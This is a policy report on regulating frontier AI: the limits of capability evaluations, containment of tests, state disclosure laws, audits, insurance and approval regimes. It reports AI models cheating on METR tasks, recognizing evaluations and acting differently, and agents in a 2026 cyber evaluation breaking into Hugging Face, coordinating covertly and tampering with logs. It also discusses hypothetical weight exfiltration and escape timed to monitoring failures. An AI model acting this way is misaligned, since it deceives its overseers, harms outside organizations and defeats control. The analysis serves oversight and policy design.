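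*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues, reports the best evidence in biology, a laboratory trial with 153 novices. They were randomly assigned to a group that could use AI models or one that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

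The trial is evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it is weaker evidence that they gave no help. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favor of the internet to 6 points in favor of AI, so the data are compatible with AI nearly doubling the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. On growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, though chance could plausibly explain that gap. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models gave a modest benefit without substantially increasing the number of novices who finished. Nobody has published a comparable trial of 2026 models.

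METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a more general ability to complete long tasks. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete in half of its attempts. The time horizon is not itself a dangerous capability, but it is relevant to loss of control because a system that can complete days-long tasks alone could carry out plans that a system limited to ten-minute tasks could not.

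METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. A model cheats when it gets credit for a task by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the work. The most lenient scoring gave an estimate about 24 times as high as the strictest, for the same model and the same behavior. If a law had set its threshold at 40 hours, a working week, a scoring rule that most legislators would not have thought to specify would have determined whether GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded it.

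It is not clear whether runs in which a model cheats should count as failures or successes. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, which favors counting the run as a failure. But it may have been able to do the task honestly, and finding a weakness in the test can take skill. A regulation can at least set the scoring rule before anyone sees the results, and require developers to report the scores under both methods if they differ widely.

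### Why a reassuring result may be wrong

Once a model completes a test's hardest task, the evaluator knows that the model's ability is at least that high but not how much higher. METR says time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and most of the span of results for GPT-5.6 Sol is above that limit. AISI's range became less useful for measuring the strongest models when Mythos Preview completed it. Evaluators can build harder tests, but they then need longer tasks and skilled people to establish how hard those tasks are, and timing an expert on a month-long task takes at least a month.

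A test can be too hard as well. In the biology trial, so few novices in either group completed the core sequence that a difference between the groups would have been hard to detect. The individual tasks were more informative because more people could do them. A good evaluation therefore includes tasks at several levels of difficulty. Under a good mandate, a result from a test that was too easy or too hard counts as missing evidence, and a developer may not report "no dangerous capability found" if the test could not have found one.

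Low scores may also reflect weak elicitation. AISI found that raising the budget on its ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. The operator needed no special skill for this, only money for more computation. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so AISI had not found the models' maximum. A developer that tests with a small budget can therefore honestly report a low score for a model that would do much better for a user who spends more on computation.

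A law can require a minimum effort: a stated budget, a given number of attempts, tools as good as those available to customers, and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. It can also require evaluators to report how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability. These rules can't guarantee that evaluators will find the best method, and users may discover it after release. The law should therefore require new tests when better tools appear, even if the weights haven't changed.

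The third weakness is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test could behave better than it does in use, or perform worse on a dangerous task than it is able to. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. It reported how often models showed signs of recognizing a test in the reasoning they write out before they answer. In one experimental run, the rate rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The paper also found evidence that greater awareness of a test leads models to take fewer covert actions against their instructions.

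These rates count only recognition that appears in the written reasoning. A model might recognize a test without mentioning it, so a low rate does not prove that the result is representative. A mention also does not prove that the model changed its behavior. Test recognition is a bigger problem for tests of what a model tends to do than for tests of what it can do. A model that takes over a simulated network has shown the ability, whether or not it knew the network was simulated. A failure or good behavior needs further checking, because the model may have recognized the test and acted differently.

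More attempts or a larger budget may not help if the model recognizes each attempt as a test. Evaluators can compare behavior in tests with behavior in ordinary use, examine a model's reasoning and internal activity, and make tests more realistic. Regulators cannot yet use any of these methods to work out how much to adjust the score. Of all the parts of a testing mandate, correcting for this problem depends most on safety science that does not exist.

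### What a pass is worth

The effect of these weaknesses can be worked out with made-up numbers. Suppose that 10 percent of the models that come up for testing are dangerous, and that the test wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones. Let p be the share of models that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and f the share of safe models that it wrongly fails. The probability that a model is dangerous although it passed is

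p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

With 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The table compares a good test with a poor one.

| | Test catches 80 percent | Test catches 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 20 | 70 |
| Safe models that pass | 810 | 810 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 2.4 percent | 8.0 percent |
| Chance that a model that failed is dangerous | 47 percent | 25 percent |

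Before the test, each model had a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. That chance falls to 2.4 percent for a model that passes the good test, but only to 8 percent for one that passes the poor test, so officials learn little from a pass on the poor test. The poor test still has some value because it identifies 30 dangerous models that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

False reassurance could cancel that value. Suppose a developer normally adds safeguards that halve the chance of harm from a dangerous model, but omits them for any model that passes. A model that passes the poor test has an 8 percent chance of being dangerous and no safeguards. An untested model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, but its safeguards cut the risk to the equivalent of 5 percent, so passing the test has increased the risk. A mandate should therefore require extra precautions after a bad result, but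 set a much higher bar for removing precautions after a good one.

Repeating the poor test helps if its errors are independent. In that case, 49 of the 100 dangerous models and 729 of the safe ones would pass both times, and a model that passed twice would have a 6.3 percent chance of being dangerous. But if dangerous models pass because they recognize tests, those that pass the first will tend to pass the second. A different kind of evidence, such as an inspection of how the model behaves in internal use, would be more useful than another test of the same design.

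The evaluator could also set a stricter threshold. If the test then caught 95 percent of dangerous models but also failed 40 percent of safe ones, a model that passed would have less than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, but 360 of the 900 safe models would wrongly fail. These wrongful failures may be tolerable if the developer merely has to add safeguards and test again, but they could be very damaging if a fail blocks the release.

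All these results also assume that 10 percent of models are dangerous, but nobody knows the true share. If it were 30 percent, a model that passed even the good test would still have an 8.7 percent chance of being dangerous. The share will probably rise as models become more capable, so passing a test of the same accuracy will provide less assurance each year.

### When the test itself does harm

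A cyber evaluation has a capable model try to break into computers, often without its usual refusals. In several of these evaluations in 2026, models reached real systems.

In the largest case, which the Los Angeles Times cited, some 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a cyber evaluation between July 11 and 13. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. The attackers seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. Their motive resembles the one behind the cheating that made METR's time horizons less certain, but this time the cheating extended beyond the test to another company's computers.

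Ten House members from both parties cited the case in a letter to House leaders, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. They said the agents had manipulated log files and that OpenAI did not know about the break-in for a week. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

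Anthropic then disclosed, on July 30, that its models had breached three real organizations during evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly. The incidents went back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents. Carelessness at one company is unlikely to explain incidents at four developers. Other evaluators may have had incidents that they didn't notice or chose not to publish.

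OpenAI's case shows that a rule applying only at release can come too late. A law that required more testing without regulating test conditions would have created more chances for the same accident to happen.

Some members of Congress have drawn this conclusion. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic representative, called in August for the FRONTIER Act, a pending federal AI bill, to include language on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Containment means keeping a system and the effects of its actions within the environment where people intend it to operate.

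A test of offensive skills should have no route to the public internet. If a task needs websites or software libraries, the test site can supply copies. Invented company names and addresses that lead nowhere outside the test site would make a mistaken attack less likely to hit a real target, and the test site should hold no working passwords for real services. Before the model is tested, somebody other than the team that built the test should try to break out of it, since Anthropic's incidents arose from faulty configuration that a written assurance of isolation would not have caught.

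Monitoring has to work even when the agents interfere with it. The site should store its logs on a separate system and ensure that the agents can't reach either the logs or the scoring software. Alerts should go to staff who are on duty and have authority to stop the test. Limiting how many agents run at once, and putting technical barriers between them, would make it harder for them to coordinate as OpenAI's agents did. If something escapes, the operator should have to stop the test, keep the evidence and warn the affected organizations at once.

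Confining a model during testing is largely a matter of ordinary computer security, so regulators could write rules for it and inspect for compliance now. But the usual methods are designed to stop intruders with human skill, and a model that can discover unknown flaws might find one in the software that confines it. Physically disconnecting the test computers from outside networks gives more protection than a software barrier, but it is expensive because the largest models run on many specialized chips in data centers that have other users. A law could require disconnection only for the most capable models and the most dangerous tests, and accept lighter measures when a test consists of written questions.

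Better isolation can make the results less reliable, because a model may find it easier to recognize a test when the network has no outside connection and no real companies. Connecting the test to real services brings back the danger that isolation was meant to remove. High-quality simulations are the better solution, but few exist and each takes a long time to build. Until there are more, a regulator should accept some loss of realism in tests of offensive skills, where an escape could hurt outsiders, and use records of supervised internal use to study everyday behavior.

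The same rules should cover contractors and government laboratories. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would receive access to the most capable models in the country, and it would want to test them intensively. A statute that binds only developers would leave the agency's test sites unregulated, and fewer outsiders could notice a failure at a classified site.

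## Mandatory disclosure, incident reports, audits and insurance

Some rules require developers to share what they already know, such as their safety plans, risk assessments and accidents, rather than run tests to learn something new. California, New York and Illinois have all passed such laws for frontier developers. As with test results, this information lowers risk only if somebody acts on it.

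### How information could prevent a catastrophe

Requiring every large developer to publish a safety plan can expose bad practice, because outsiders can compare each plan with competitors' plans and, after an accident, with what the company did. A company that expects this scrutiny may run a test it would otherwise have skipped. But a plan can be too vague to compare, and its readers may have no influence over the company. Customers have little incentive to enforce these plans, because a business that buys a model to write software would bear almost none of the harm if the same model helped someone start a pandemic.

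Confidential reports can give officials evidence that companies don't publish. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and send the summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Internal use is the stage outsiders see least, so even a summary could be valuable. However, the developer decides what to assess and what to leave out of the summary, and the office needs staff who can tell a good assessment from a poor one. SB 53 also gives the office no power to order changes if an assessment is alarming.

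Incident reports can reveal warning signs early. Anthropic disclosed its models' April breaches only at the end of July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A report in the spring might have led other companies to check how well they had isolated their own tests. That could have happened only if Anthropic had noticed the breaches at once, the law had required it to report them, and an official had passed on the warning.

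### The three state laws

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York finalized its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July.

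All three use nearly the same definitions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how New York adopted a revenue test for large developers and reduced its penalties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final version also dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections.

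| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ operations in training | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
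| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, and employees can sue | None in the act | Yes, but no new right to sue |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

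The computing threshold is high enough that a trillion-weight model trained on ten trillion tokens would fall below it unless later training added much more computation. The revenue test excludes some developers that exceed the threshold. A laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a frontier model and earn little from customers. It would have to report incidents but not publish a safety framework. In California and Illinois, the penalties for breaking these duties also apply only to large developers.

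California's maximum penalty for a violation is less than one day's revenue for a large developer, since a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. The risk of embarrassment, and the risk that a court case will reveal internal documents, probably deter such companies more than the penalty does.

The reporting deadlines differ in length and in when they start. In California, developers have 15 days from discovering an incident. In Illinois, they have 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that one occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the New York governor's memo, when she first signed the act, described 72 hours from the developer's own determination that an incident had occurred. A developer could postpone that determination by continuing to investigate,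 which the Illinois wording makes harder. None of these periods starts until the developer notices the incident. OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face break-in for a week, so a report could lawfully have reached California 22 days after the event.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
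- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Illinois uses the same list. The first three items apply only after someone has been harmed, so they work poorly as early warnings. If a criminal group stole the weights of the world's most capable model, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft until someone died or was hurt.

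Deception is the only item on the list that covers a near miss, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Whether the Hugging Face case qualifies is open to argument. The exclusion would apply only if the hacking test was designed to elicit the reported tampering with logs. Even if it didn't apply, the developer would still have to decide whether the tampering showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and there is no agreed way to measure that.

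Legislators could remove most of this dependence on safety science by listing events that a developer can observe. If the law required developers to report every theft of weights, every unauthorized entry into an outside computer and every case of a model altering its own logs, they would not need to estimate risk. They would file more reports, many about harmless events, and the state would need staff to sort them.

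### Whistleblowers

Employees can report what a company leaves out of its official documents. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* describes whistleblower protection as a way to get early warnings from the people closest to frontier development. SB 53 forbids developers to punish covered employees for reporting, or to prevent them from reporting by contract, when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also protects reports that the company has broken the law. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

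An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Illinois copied the ban on retaliation but not this burden of proof or the right to sue, so employees there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Both states limit the special protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A billing engineer who discovers a cover-up would not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law may still help. The protection requires almost no safety science. Its main weakness is that an employee has to recognize the danger and be willing to risk a career in a small industry, even with legal protection.

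### The first year of SB 53

There is still little public evidence of what SB 53 has changed. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first summary of them until January 2027. The summary must be anonymous, but there are only about five frontier developers, so any account detailed enough to be useful might identify the company. Officials may therefore have to leave out much of what other developers could learn from.

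The published frameworks are easier to find but are weak evidence of the law's effect. According to Brookings, much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claimed to do, so a framework published in 2026 might have appeared without the law. SB 53 probably matters more for developers that would otherwise have published nothing, and in later years, when competition might tempt companies to stop publishing. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

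The clearest result of California's SB 53 so far is that other states have imitated it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) credits it with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the three laws a national standard in practice because developers sell the same models across the country.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. These views are compatible, since transparency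 can be the right place to start without being sufficient. The Carnegie Endowment also calls SB 53 a first step. It wants California to build its evaluation capacity, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

### What an auditor can certify

Illinois requires an annual audit to verify compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York law has an equivalent. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party with expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.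 The audit report states whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to make five attempts at each task in a cyber evaluation, followed by a review by a named executive. An auditor can count the attempts in the logs and check that the executive signed before the release. The auditor can then certify that the company kept its promise, but not that five attempts were adequate. If a competitor promised 50 attempts and made only 40, its auditor would report a deviation, even though its test was much better.

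To certify that a framework is adequate, an auditor would need a standard for how thoroughly to test, which scores are dangerous and how well safeguards must work. The Illinois law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed standards developed over decades, but there are no agreed equivalents for catastrophic AI risk. Until there are, auditors can only check whether a company does what it says.

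California and Illinois both penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to commit to as little as possible. A regulator could counter this by setting minimum content for frameworks, such as a number of attempts or a computing budget for tests. New York's new office may be well placed to do this because the state gave it rulemaking authority.

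The Illinois audit also has gaps that are legal rather than scientific. It covers compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report incidents is in a separate section, so an auditor would examine incidents mainly by checking any commitments about them in the framework. The public receives a redacted report. The act also allows redactions in the copy that officials may request, although another clause allows for the possibility that they hold an unredacted one. A simple amendment could give the attorney general the full text.

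Independent oversight will be difficult because few people have the necessary skills, and they move between the companies and the bodies that watch them. Since *Trust but Verify* was written, one contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. A ban on financial interests does not stop auditors from hoping for a job at the company they audit. A waiting period before they could accept one would help, but it would also make auditing less attractive to the few who are qualified.

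A voluntary federal accord may bring auditors into the companies before the Illinois requirement starts. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and it has no legal force, according to press accounts. The administration's Super Intelligence Force has given the companies until December 31 to hire the auditors. A company that misses the deadline risks bad publicity but no fine under the accord. Companies can sign contracts by then, but three months is too short to develop a standard for judging whether a frontier model is safe, so the first audits will probably concentrate on internal controls.

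### Compulsory insurance

An insurer has a stronger motive than an auditor to find out whether precautions work, because it loses money if they don't. A legislature could use this motive by requiring frontier developers to buy liability insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes a qualified case for this requirement. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the paper.

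Insurance can make a company less careful, because it has less reason to prevent losses that an insurer will cover. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by making the company pay part of each loss, inspecting its practices, refusing coverage unless it takes certain precautions, or charging safer companies less. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts prevent more damage than the moral hazard causes.

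The best argument for requiring insurance is that a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a precaution would halve a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an accident costing $100 billion. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. A developer with $10 billion in assets could lose only that amount, even if a court held it liable for everything, so the precaution would save it only $5 million a year. If the law required a $20 billion policy, and the insurer lowered the premium to match the reduced risk, the developer would save another $10 million a year. Its total savings would be three times as large as without insurance, but still less than a third of the expected harm prevented.

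The extra $10 million depends on accurate pricing. If the insurer charged the same premium with or without the precaution, the developer would again save only $5 million. Car insurers can estimate risks from millions of past accidents, but AI insurers have no past AI catastrophes to learn from. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe could be from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected yearly payout on the $20 billion policy would be from $2 million to $200 million. Competition could push premiums toward the low end. Trout acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes underpriced risks to win business.

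Policy limits are low for a related reason. An insurer normally covers many customers whose accidents are independent, so most customers' premiums pay for the losses of a few. There are only about five frontier developers, and they use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's models may also be in the others'. A single accident could cost far more than decades of premiums. Insurers therefore cap what they will pay, and Trout notes that they typically exclude catastrophic risks. A policy would be worthless after a lasting loss of human control, because there might be no court to award damages and no one to collect them.

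Trout proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks at a few major developers. He prefers a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, giving it a reason to care about their safety. He would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they cover, because the risk stays with that company. He opposes a broad mandate with low coverage limits because market forces already give companies reason to prevent small accidents and harm to their own customers. Insurance adds more when the victims are outsiders. One objection is that a mutual's owners might prefer lenient standards that suit them all, especially for losses above the policy limit, which the mutual would not have to pay.

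Insurance could improve some of developers' conduct even if insurers can't credibly forecast a catastrophe. An insurer that had to compensate companies like Hugging Face would have good reason to require isolated test sites, separate logs and staff on call before covering a developer. Inspectors can check those measures now, and some would also make a worse escape less likely. Insurance would help less with dangers that cause no insurable accidents first, such as a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to take control.

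### Dependence on safety science

Dependence on safety science is low for disclosure and rises for audits and insurance.

| | Disclosure and incident reports | Audits | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training computation and revenue, which are easy to count | The same | The same |
| Link between threshold and harm | Loose, but tolerable for a reporting duty | Loose, but tolerable for an inspection | Missing: a loss estimate from which to set the required cover |
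| Safeguard | Not part of the rule | Whatever the developer promised | Ordinary security works; missing for misaligned models |
| Check on compliance | Easy for published documents; hard for omissions | Easy for records; missing for adequacy | Easy to confirm a policy; hard to confirm that its price reflects the risk |
| Later changes | Incident reports can show where to tighten the rule | Missing: an agreed standard of adequacy | Missing: a record of catastrophic claims |
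| Default outcome when evidence is missing | The model stays in use | The model stays in use | Depends on whether anyone offers cover |
| Dependence on safety science | Low | Medium | Medium for security conditions; high for pricing catastrophe |

The grade for incident reports would rise to medium if the law kept tests such as "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the developer would have to judge the danger before it knew whether it must report.

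If frontier AI developers must carry insurance but no insurer will sell the required policy, the rule becomes a ban on frontier development, whether or not the legislature intended one. The government could prevent that by offering the cover itself, but taxpayers would then bear the risk, and developers would have less reason to reduce it.

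## Government approval before release

Under an approval regime, a developer may not release a frontier model until a regulator is satisfied that it is safe enough. Disclosure and audit rules leave a model in use while the evidence is incomplete. An approval rule keeps it off the market, so the developer bears the cost of missing evidence.

This reversal of the burden of proof matters most when evaluators cannot rule out a danger, as happened with biological weapons in 2025. As long as evaluations remain inconclusive, who bears the burden of proof will probably determine more release decisions than the exact wording of the standard.

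Proposals for government approval of AI systems predate the current bills. OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A bill in the 2023–2024 U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee these models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would keep an advanced AI system out of interstate and foreign commerce until the system met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would run the tests. The bill's stated purposes also include giving Congress the data it needs to regulate, so the same tests would have to determine whether a system can be released and help Congress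 decide what the release criteria should be.

### The federal proposals of late 2026

The best-known bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would license inspectors instead of models. Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced it on July 23, 2026. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed "independent verification organizations" would assess whether a very large developer's safety framework is adequate, whereas Illinois auditors will only check whether a company follows its framework. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, the bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks and the rules for inspectors. The bill also counts the theft of model weights as a reportable incident even if no one is hurt, while California counts it only if someone is. A forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely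 creates its implementing office*, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions establishes the office that must do this work.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use only after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", so the government would have to establish the danger, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on November 19. The revised bill would keep state laws that protect the public more strongly than the federal rules, whereas the July text would have barred states from adding new substantive duties in several areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that she had not released the revised text a week after the summary.

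Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released their outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's summary. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. Maloy said companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. But as Jacobs described it, the power to stop a model covers only a "serious and immediate danger". The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a different proposal, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead model testing.

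Two other drafts would let the government block a model. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed one of them, according to a Reuters report summarized by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their bill would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophe, and would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court. The other draft is Anthropic's. Before blocking a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s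 weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

| Proposal | What officials could stop | What would justify stopping it | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Deployment | The system has not met the safety criteria | No release |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Development, deployment or internal use | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays in use |
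| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Dangerous models | Serious and immediate danger | The model stays in use |
| Anthropic's draft | Release or use | A judge accepts that the model poses a near-term risk of large, specified harms | The model stays in use |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, by contrast, is a licensing proposal. Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on December 3, 2026. His announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, promised oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. In October, he had argued that voluntary commitments cannot last because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind its competitors, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

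Transformer, a publication on AI policy, wrote on December 4 that the MONITOR Act would formalize what the administration already does. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates the administration's change of attitude to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Companies that join the voluntary review scheme created in June have reason to heed officials' objections, because the officials reviewing their models have already restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models. This resembles informal approval, but nobody has published the standard, and companies can legally decline to take part. A license would make the review compulsory, but how strict it was would depend on what applicants must prove and what happens if the agency misses its deadline.

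### What goes into a safety case

A real approval rule would require the developer to submit a safety case, starting with a claim narrow enough for a reviewer to challenge. For example, a company that wants its engineers to use a new coding model inside its own data center for six months could claim that the model will not copy its weights to an outside computer in that time. This claim is specific about the use, the harm and the period, while "the model is safe" is too vague. A full safety case would need similar claims for other harms.

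The company could argue that the model is unable to steal weights. To test this, it would give the model the same access it would have at work, instruct it to steal a dummy set of weights, and show that it fails. A reviewer would ask how hard the company had tried to make the model succeed, since failure after little effort is weak evidence. Inability is a good argument for weak models, but it will stop being valid as models improve.

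Another argument is that safeguards would stop a model that tried to copy its weights out of the data center. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes. If the data center's equipment lets out only two gigabytes a day, copying them would take 1,000 days. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut that to 250 days, which is still longer than the six months in the claim. Tenfold compression would cut it to 100 days and defeat the argument, so a reviewer would want evidence about how far anyone can compress weights without ruining the model. The reviewer would also check whether the model could change the limit or persuade an employee to carry out a disk. A daily limit this low would be useless for a popular public service, because a company that sent its customers a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, would send out twice the size of the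 weights every day.

The company could also argue that the model will not try, even if it could succeed. It might present records of good behavior in tests and supervised work, along with studies of the model's internal activity. This argument depends most on science that does not yet exist, because a model that behaved well only when it recognized a test could produce the same records. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports mandatory audits, as saying that it is becoming harder to understand why models act as they do.

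Developers will usually combine these arguments. If there is a 1 percent chance that the model tries to escape and a 1 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, the chance that it escapes is 1 in 10,000. But the estimate of success must be based on the attempts the model would actually make. If the developer measured it with attempts at random times, it could be much too low for a model that waits until the monitoring fails.

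A good reviewer looks for the assumption that would do the most damage if wrong, and tests it without relying on the company's staff. Approval should also lapse under stated conditions, such as when the company gives the model new tools or runs many more copies of it.

### Why clean tests are not enough

A developer might hope to avoid these arguments by running a huge number of tests. Suppose a model fails dangerously with probability p on each trial. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, makes that chance equal to 0.05:

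(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A hundred trials without a failure therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of 3 percent. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure. At ten minutes each, these would take 57 years if run one after another, or three weeks with 1,000 copies of the model running at once. One failure in n trials would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7/n. If the developer then retrained the model to fix the fault, it would have to restart the trials, because the earlier ones tested a different model.

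A wealthy company could perhaps afford three million trials, but even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. At that rate, a model that handled 100 million tasks a day could fail 100 times a day. That might be acceptable if each failure broke a spreadsheet, but not if each were an attempt to escape.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but evaluators generate large test sets by varying a smaller number of scenarios. If the three million trials consisted of 1,000 versions of each of 3,000 scenarios, and the model behaved the same way in every version of a scenario, the developer would have only 3,000 independent trials. The upper bound would then be one in 1,000.

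The trials must also resemble the situations the model will face in use. Users will give it tools and tasks that nobody tested, and attackers will search for requests that make it fail. If one real situation in 10,000 is unlike any test, no number of clean trials can push the upper bound on the failure rate below one in 10,000, because the model might fail in all of those situations. A real opportunity to escape may well be one of them. And if the model recognizes tests, its behavior in all three million trials may differ from its behavior in use.

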